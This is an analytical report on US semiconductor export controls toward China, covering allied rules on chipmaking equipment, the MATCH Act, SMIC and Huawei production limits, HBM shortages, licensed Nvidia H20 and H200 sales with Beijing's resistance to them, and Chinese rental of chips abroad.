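Washington had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by persuading the Dutch government not to license their export. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had lobbied The Hague for months, and that a Commerce Department audit had found too little American content in the machine to pass the 25% de minimis threshold. The Dutch government let ASML's licence for a Chinese sale lapse, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

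After October 2022 the United States asked the Netherlands and Japan to match its wider equipment controls. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023. It covers 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection, and exporters need an individual licence to ship them anywhere except 42 friendly countries and territories. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September. It covers some deposition equipment and immersion lithography machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models.

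Neither rule names China, and neither government published a list of Chinese chip plants like the American one. The Dutch threshold also left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, older immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips with more effort. The widest remaining gap is servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, including models they could no longer sell there. The equipment needs constant calibration and new parts, so both companies keep full-time staff at their customers' plants.

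Chinese buyers had more than nine months between the American rule and the Japanese one, and almost eleven before the Dutch one. ASML could also deliver some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023, under licences it already held. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, and reached 49% in early 2024. Stockpiling was only part of the reason. ASML was also filling old Chinese orders that it had put off when other customers wanted more machines, and many of the machines went to plants making older kinds of chips. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives calculated that China had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, nearly all of it legally.

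In October 2023, BIS closed part of the gap itself by setting the de minimis threshold at zero for the older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese plants. It exempted machines from countries that had them on their own control lists. In September 2024, the Dutch government added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its list, and ASML then applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for those licences.

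Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that American officials had threatened Japan and the Netherlands with the foreign direct product rule if their companies kept supplying China as before. It also reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with economic retaliation, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. BIS exempted both countries when it expanded its foreign direct product rules for equipment that December.

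### South Korea and Taiwan

BIS did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan from the American equipment rules in December 2024, so the rules apply directly to goods that their companies make with American technology.

South Korea's main concern has been its companies' factories in China. Samsung makes much of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes much of its DRAM in Wuxi. Both plants need American tools. BIS gave the two companies one-year waivers in October 2022 and open-ended permission a year later. It cancelled that permission in 2025 and replaced it with annual licences for 2026. The annual renewal gives the United States leverage over South Korea that it lacks over the Netherlands, since ASML has no comparable factories in China. South Korea still has not done everything the United States wanted. When China restricted purchases from the American memory maker Micron in 2023, the United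 States reportedly asked that Samsung and SK Hynix not take over Micron's Chinese sales, and a South Korean official replied that this was for the companies to decide.

Taiwan had for years barred its chipmakers from using their newest processes in mainland China, to protect its own security and its main industry. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend processors until September 2020, when an American foreign direct product rule cut Huawei off. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a newer Ascend and found a processor made by TSMC, apparently ordered through the Chinese designer Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and then suspended advanced production for other Chinese AI chip designers. BIS tightened its rules for foreign foundries in January 2025 and changed them again in November 2026. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International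 Corporation, China's largest contract chipmaker) to its own list of buyers to whom sales need government approval. Of the four partners, Taiwan came closest to the American practice of naming companies, though American law already covered most of what Taiwanese companies could have sold to those two.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill in Congress to close the remaining gaps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give the administration 150 days to get every allied country that makes key equipment to ban its sale and servicing, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If a country still fell short, the administration would have to extend American controls to that country's exports, through the foreign direct product rule or a de minimis threshold of zero.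 The administration could lift those controls if the country later adopted its own.

The bill as introduced lists all immersion lithography machines "regardless of overlay", which would remove the Dutch threshold. Its definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training. The bill also covers any plant that Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC own or have ever owned. It exempts factories that foreign companies already run in China, which protects Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. ChinaTalk describes the resulting controls as almost immutable, but the House bill as introduced would have expired after five years.

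The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, and its supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that on 8 December Senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and might slip to 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, the text includes the MATCH Act, and Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

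The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) quotes an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the bill threatens €5–7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales. That is 15–21% of the company's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. Morningstar added that demand is strong enough for ASML to sell most of those machines elsewhere. Lost sales therefore do not fully explain the Dutch objection. Prime Minister Rob Jetten argues that Europe must decide its own economic future, and the cabinet holds that the Netherlands should choose what Dutch companies export.

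The servicing ban would probably have the largest effect in China, though how large is unknown. Some experts believe that the affected machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire local engineers in China, who could work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. The laser in a deep ultraviolet machine wears out, and the authorised suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply a substitute. Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, but China has no lithography machine to replace ASML's.

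Allies have aligned their controls with Washington's, and Washington has come to rely more on pressure and less on persuasion. On EUV in 2019, it mostly had to persuade, because its de minimis rule didn't cover the machine. Shared interest explains part of the 2023 rules. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the aims were to prevent military misuse, avoid unwanted dependencies and preserve Dutch technological leadership, which are plausible aims for the home country of ASML. But the Dutch cabinet acted only after Washington did. Its September 2024 decision is the clearest case of pressure, since it required Dutch licences for the same machines that BIS had already restricted. The foreign direct product rule seems to work best when an ally can regain authority over its own exports by adopting the control. It has worked less well on servicing, where a ban would cost companies steady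 income and the United States has so far only made threats.

### What SMIC can make without EUV

TechInsights found 7-nanometre features in a bitcoin-mining chip from SMIC in July 2022, three months before the American equipment rule. A Huawei phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor went on sale in August 2023. In December 2025 TechInsights found that a chip in a newer Huawei phone was made with a process denser than SMIC's 7-nanometre one but much less dense than the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020. By then TSMC was starting production at 2 nanometres.

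SMIC can make advanced chips, but at a high cost. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for comparable processes, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's main AI processor, the Ascend 910C, was close to 40%, up from 20%.

Low yields hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. In the simplest model, defects fall at random on the wafer, and the share of good chips is

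yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 6.65 square centimetres each. If 40% of these dies work, D is about 0.14 per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1.1 square centimetres made on the same line would then have a yield of about 86%. Real factories do somewhat better than the model, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest. Even so, the difference helps explain how SMIC could supply Huawei with processors for millions of phones while AI chips remained scarce.

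### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thinned DRAM chips joined by thousands of copper-filled holes in the silicon. In December 2024, BIS made it a controlled item in its own right. The control applies to stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package area. An HBM3 stack, the type in the H100, delivers up to 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS said that all HBM then in production exceeded the limit. Because BIS applied a foreign direct product rule, the control covers stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. It doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Chinese buyers could still get HBM in the H20.

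Chinese companies had months of warning before the control, and Reuters reported in August 2024 that they were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. It also reported that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had built up about 13 million stacks, which would be enough for roughly 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each.

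China's best hope of making its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), a state-backed DRAM maker founded in Hefei in 2016. BIS left it off the Entity List in December 2024, so American companies could keep supplying its less advanced production lines. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Huawei 910C chips. That forecast now looks too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that CXMT and the flash maker YMTC were booming but that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. Huawei sells processors with HBM that it brands as its own, but it has not said who makes the memory.

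Prices also suggest a shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon, its main Chinese rival, had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%. The control can't explain the whole increase, because AI data centres have made memory scarce worldwide.

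Huawei's next Ascend chip faces the same problem. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM. In February 2027, Huawei researchers will present a custom memory design with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard type. A wider connection can move more data at a given speed per wire, which would help a company that can't get the fastest memory chips. But the design requires bonding whole wafers together in five layers, and it is still a conference paper, some way from mass production.

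### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four. Dividing each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the H100's 15,830 makes the estimates comparable. The 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,800, so it counts as 0.81 of an H100 and each of its two dies as 0.40.

| Estimate | Year | Ascend output | H100 equivalents |
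|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, June 2025 | 2025 | at most 200,000 chips | at most 160,000 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2025 | up to 1 million dies | up to 400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 chips | up to 650,000 |
| Bloomberg on Huawei's plans, September 2025 | 2026 | up to 1.6 million dies | up to 650,000 |
| CXMT's memory alone, on SemiAnalysis's forecast | 2026 | 250,000 chips | 200,000 |

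The conversion treats every chip as a 910C, which overstates the total for 2025, when Huawei also sold the weaker 910B. For 2026 the estimate could be too high or too low. According to Huawei's specifications, the Ascend 950 series has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100, because Huawei designed those chips for faster memory and better links rather than more arithmetic per package. TPP also doesn't account for memory, software or reliability, all of which matter in use.

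Much of the disagreement is about what counts as Chinese production. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies before it discovered the diversion. That is enough for a million 910Cs. An estimate that includes those dies and stockpiled Samsung memory measures how many chips Huawei can assemble. Kessler may have been describing something narrower, and as the official in charge of the controls, he also had a reason to give a low figure.

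Memory probably limits Huawei's AI chip production more than SMIC's wafer capacity does. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. At a 40% yield, 32 of them work, enough for 16 chips at two dies each. SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 chips would then require about 50,000 wafers, or some 4,200 a month. Most estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity at tens of thousands of wafers a month, though phone processors use some of it. Memory supply is harder to increase. Once the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out, Huawei can finish only as many AI chips as it can find HBM for.

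Even the high estimates are small compared with American output. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output is forecast to grow faster than Huawei's. Huawei looks much stronger when measured by its share of the Chinese market. In June 2026, Deng described Huawei and Cambricon as set to dominate that market (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, 2026). But their share rises whenever Nvidia sells less in China, even if they make no additional chips.

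### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics argue that China would have kept buying foreign machines and chips if Washington had let it, and that the controls created the competitors they were meant to prevent. The case for selling Nvidia chips to China to keep it dependent rests on the same reasoning.

China was trying to build its own chip industry before the US export controls of October 2022. It launched a research programme for chipmaking equipment in 2008, and a national investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another 204 billion in 2019. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan published in 2015, set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. SMIC's 7-nanometre chip also came before the October 2022 rule. However, 2022 is an imperfect starting point for comparison, because the United States had already cut off ZTE in 2018,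 restricted Huawei in 2019 and put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020.

The state spent more after 2022. A third round of the fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, as much as the first two combined. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The controls probably made this demand easier to enforce, because chipmakers that might lose their foreign suppliers at any time have a reason to accept worse Chinese machines. Chinese equipment makers then get demanding customers and production lines on which to find faults, which subsidies alone could not provide.

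Sales figures don't show an obvious acceleration in Chinese toolmakers' growth after the US export controls of October 2022. Naura, the largest of them, doubled its revenue from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024, growing about 43% a year, compared with about 54% a year between 2019 and 2022. Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and earlier restrictions may already have helped Naura before 2022, but its faster growth before the October 2022 controls makes it harder to credit them with its rise. Chinese purchases of foreign equipment also rose between 2022 and 2024, so Chinese tools were adding to foreign ones more than replacing them.

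Economic research supports one part of the critics' case. In a 2024 paper, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target, and did not make up for the loss by moving supply chains home or to friendly countries. They lost a total of $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment also fell. The study shows that controls take business away from American companies and open up a market that Chinese suppliers could fill, but it doesn't measure how good the Chinese replacements are.

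An industry can grow when it is cut off from a stronger competitor. The economist Réka Juhász (2018) compared regions of the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars, when the blockade disrupted trade with Britain much more in some places than in others. The regions better protected from British competition built more mechanised cotton-spinning capacity and kept their advantage after the wars. But the spinning machines were simple enough for French workshops to build, and EUV lithography machines are far more complex.

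The effect of the controls seems to depend on how far behind Chinese suppliers already were. In etching, deposition and cleaning, they had usable products and gained customers when chipmakers lost access to American suppliers. In lithography, they have put great effort into replacing foreign machines but have not succeeded so far. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. HBM is in between, since CXMT already makes good ordinary DRAM but has not mastered stacking it at scale. Any substitution the controls have sped up in lithography and HBM has not yet removed the bottleneck in Huawei's production.

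## The H20 and H200: sales Washington allowed and Beijing discouraged

Huawei's shortage of memory gives Chinese companies that want more computing power good reason to keep buying from Nvidia. In 2025 and 2026 the American government allowed them to buy first the H20 and then the much stronger H200, but Chinese officials held back purchases of both chips.

### The H20 licence and the 15% share

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the October 2023 limits and sold it in China without a licence for more than a year. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there, or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS published no rule; it can impose such a requirement by notifying a single company. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge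 for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

The halt lasted three months. In July, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration promised to let shipments resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was also part of a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reports that President Donald Trump confirmed in August that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. No regulation yet required the payment, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's call with investors that month.

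On its August earnings call, transcribed by AlphaStreet, Nvidia said it could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical issues eased. By late October it had earned only about $50 million under its licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025), so the government's 15% share would be about $7.5 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that large orders "never materialized". She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

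### The H200 and the 25% payment

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. He called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The label matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia can import the chips into the United States, pay a 25% tariff and then send them to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes.

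BIS's January 2026 rule doesn't mention the payment. But the rule's easier review standard covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia must import the chips first to use it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff increase covers chips in the same performance range.

BIS set the rule's limits to fit two existing chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, both a little below the limits. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20.

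The 50% cap on shipments to China is looser than it sounds, because it is half of all the chips of a given model that American customers have received since it first went on sale. American companies had been buying H200s since 2024. If they had received a million by the time Nvidia applied, Nvidia could have sent 500,000 to China.

Other conditions concern the users. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and confirm that no military user will get the chips or remote access to them. If the buyer rents out computing time, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS. BIS would find it hard to check compliance with this last condition inside a Chinese data centre.

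### How the chips compare

These figures come from the manufacturers' specifications, with TPP calculated from the dense rate.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,830 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | about 60,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 | 22 |
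| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |

The B300 brings in most of Nvidia's revenue, and Rubin is its successor. The B300's high TPP comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers; based on its 8-bit speed, its TPP would be about 40,000. Rubin's TPP would be 200,000 based on Nvidia's highest 4-bit figure, which depends on compressing data as the chip runs.

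The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed, so allowing its sale helped Chinese training runs far more than allowing the H20's had. It also beats Huawei's chips on every measure in the table except memory, where the 950DT has slightly more. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by joining 384 of its 910Cs into one system, but that uses a lot of electricity and scarce chips. An American laboratory with Rubin chips still has about nine times as much arithmetic speed per chip as a Chinese one with H200s.

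### Licensed, ordered and delivered

By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the limit at 100,000 chips per company, which would allow up to a million in total. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. This sometimes meant overriding objections from other departments, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). American licensing therefore did not cause the delay in deliveries.

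Yet Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Nvidia's accounts show that shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China for the next quarter, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there.

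Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports into the mainland (carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already cleared American controls. They were of little use there because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

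The estimate of 600,000 chips in the stockpile comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's revenue from these chips over the two quarters was less than $3.3 billion, which equals the sale of at most 110,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Either most of the stockpile was unsold or the estimate is too high. The number that entered the mainland with Beijing's approval is probably in the tens of thousands, since Reuters's sources said only that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

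On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Huang had resigned the week before and returned to the post later that month. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links the halt to Huang's departure and to new American export rules issued the day before. If the stockpile is close to as large as Reuters reported, Nvidia also had little reason to send more.

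### Beijing's measures against American chips

Chinese officials have published very little about this policy. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists with unnamed sources.

| Date | Measure | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The internet regulator summons Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 | Official notice |
| August 2025 | Officials urge companies to avoid the H20, above all for government work | Bloomberg |
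| September 2025 | The market regulator finds, provisionally, that Nvidia broke antitrust law | Official notice |
| September 2025 | The internet regulator tells large companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip for China | *Financial Times* |
| October 2025 | Customs officers step up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports | *Financial Times* |
| November 2025 | New state-funded data centres must use Chinese AI chips | Reuters |
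| January 2026 | Customs officers receive instructions to keep the H200 out; later that month, officials approve a first batch | Reuters |
| July 2026 | Officials offer companies limited purchases of the H200 for training | The Information |

Neither official notice banned a chip. The internet regulator asked Nvidia whether the H20 had a "backdoor" that could be used to track it or shut it down, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The other notice, an antitrust finding, concerned conditions that China had attached to Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020.

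The measures that did restrict buying were unpublished. For data centres, Reuters reported that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects one by one. Officials can easily relax an unpublished instruction for a favoured company or deny that it exists, and reporters can easily get it slightly wrong. But Nvidia made only $50 million in H20 sales after hoping for billions, which is strong evidence that the instructions existed and that companies followed them.

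By mid-2026 the policy had become more selective. The Information reported in July that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could get permission to buy some H200s for training, that the total might be below 200,000, and that Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running models. This division suits the hardware, because Nvidia's chips and software are hardest to replace in training. Companies can more easily run a finished model on Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek does with V4.

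Washington wasn't much more transparent than Beijing about the H20. It imposed the licence requirement through a notice to the company, and the 15% payment rested on an understanding with the White House. Washington didn't publish its terms until the H200, and even then it left the 25% out of the export rule.

### The case for selling

Huang's main argument is that cutting China off from Nvidia's chips could lead its developers to build a rival software platform and sell it around the world. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform the company has developed since 2007, and most AI code is written for it. A laboratory that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt and retune that code and find new faults. Few will do so while they can buy Nvidia's chips. If the United States cuts them off, they have to switch, and each one that does improves Huawei's software for the next.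 In his December 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) put first among his principles that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. In April he had called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI when the administration made these decisions, argued that an American ban handed Huawei the whole Chinese market, and with it the revenue and scale to compete abroad. He thought selling China chips less advanced than Nvidia's best would take some of that market from Huawei while American companies kept the lead. Lutnick put it more bluntly in July 2025, saying that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

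Trump also said that H200 sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports, and Nvidia said much the same of the H20. This economic argument has weakened. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier, though almost none of it came from data-centre sales to China, and its research spending rose by 64%. A quarter of the $2.4 billion in later sales would be $600 million, which is very little relative to the federal budget.

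The software argument has better support. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Chinese companies have also kept ordering American chips when they could. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These orders show that the companies still want Nvidia's chips, though they may not be filled, as Beijing had stopped purchases of the similar 6000D a year earlier.

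### The case against, and what Beijing's refusals show

Opponents of the sales answer that Chinese laboratories lack computing power more than anything else, so selling them chips gives them what the controls were meant to withhold. The 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to admit would equal about 200,000 H100s in TPP. That is more than Kessler's estimate of Huawei's entire 2025 output and nearly a third of SemiAnalysis's much higher estimate. In the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

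Much of the disagreement over these sales depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. If it is short of customers, each Nvidia sale takes one away and slows Huawei down, as Sacks argued. If it can already sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's supply without reducing Huawei's sales. The evidence from 2026 favours opponents of the sales. Huawei has raised its prices sharply and asked buyers of its next chip to supply their own memory, which a company with unsold stock would not do. Sacks's argument could become stronger if Chinese memory production catches up, because Nvidia would then compete with Huawei for the same orders.

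Chinese companies' dependence on American chips also requires their government's permission. The companies behaved roughly as Huang predicted: they ordered Nvidia's chips, bought them through intermediaries, and by October 2026 were being offered servers with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000), three times the price a year earlier. Chinese officials treated this dependence as a danger. According to the *Financial Times*, some of them found Lutnick's remark insulting and pushed harder against the H20 because of it. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cites a report in which Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy.

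Washington's conduct also made dependence on American chips less attractive. It allowed H20 sales, stopped them without warning and allowed them again within about 18 months. A Chinese company that had built its plans around the chip would have learned to keep a second supplier. A later cut-off would also recover little, because chips already in China keep working for years.

The refusals are also a problem for opponents of the sales. Beijing would have taken every H200 on offer if it cared only about computing power. Instead, it accepted a worse shortage to protect Chinese chipmakers' market, which suggests that it expects the competition to last long enough for a domestic industry to be worth building. Beijing may also have thought the shortage tolerable because Chinese companies could rent or smuggle some of what it would not let them import. Its rationing reduces the harm that opponents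 feared from the sales, but only while Beijing continues it. If Beijing changed its mind, a few hundred thousand H200s in Hong Kong could cross the border within weeks.

### One trade restricted from both ends

American and Chinese officials have both restricted the sale of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but for nearly opposite reasons. Washington worries about what China could do with the chips, while Beijing worries about what Washington could do if China relies on them. The United States requires sellers to get licenses, whereas China mostly pressures Chinese companies not to buy, and there is no sign that either country copied the other's legal approach.

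Beijing's policy on state-funded data centres resembles another US law more closely than the export controls do. Since 2019 the United States has barred federal agencies from buying telecoms equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, also on security grounds. But China had been telling state bodies to replace foreign technology for years before that, so a shared fear of foreign equipment in sensitive places explains the similarity better than copying does.

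The timing also counts against retaliation. Beijing summoned Nvidia about two weeks after Washington agreed to let it sell the H20 in China again, and told customs officers to keep out the H200 just as BIS was easing the rule for that chip. A government retaliating against American restrictions would have relaxed when they were lifted. Bargaining may still have played a part. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. They were asking for the component Huawei needed to make AI chips while turning away finished chips from Nvidia, which fits a policy of building a domestic industry better than one of retaliation.

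## Chips rented or diverted through third countries

Chinese companies have been able to use Nvidia's best chips without lawfully importing them, either by renting time on chips in data centres abroad, which American law allowed until November 2026, or by using chips smuggled into China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Nobody can measure smuggling precisely, but a share near that size would help explain why Beijing felt able to reject the H200.

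### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

BIS concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Only data moves, while the processor stays in place. After October 2022, this reading let Chinese companies rent chips they could no longer buy. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a *Financial Times* report that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, could still use A100s this way. BIS revised the chip limits a year later, but the Washington research centre CNAS (2023) listed cloud access among the problems the revision left unresolved.

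The November 2023 licence requirement for data centres with a Chinese parent narrowed the gap, because Chinese companies then needed someone else to own the chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, so the two companies were not very independent of each other.

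Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. That is more than three times the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China under American licences. In a smaller but still substantial deal, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia.

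By August 2026, BIS was mapping these rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the review to the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which drew attention to how much Chinese developers could do with chips they did not own.

### How many chips reached China unlawfully

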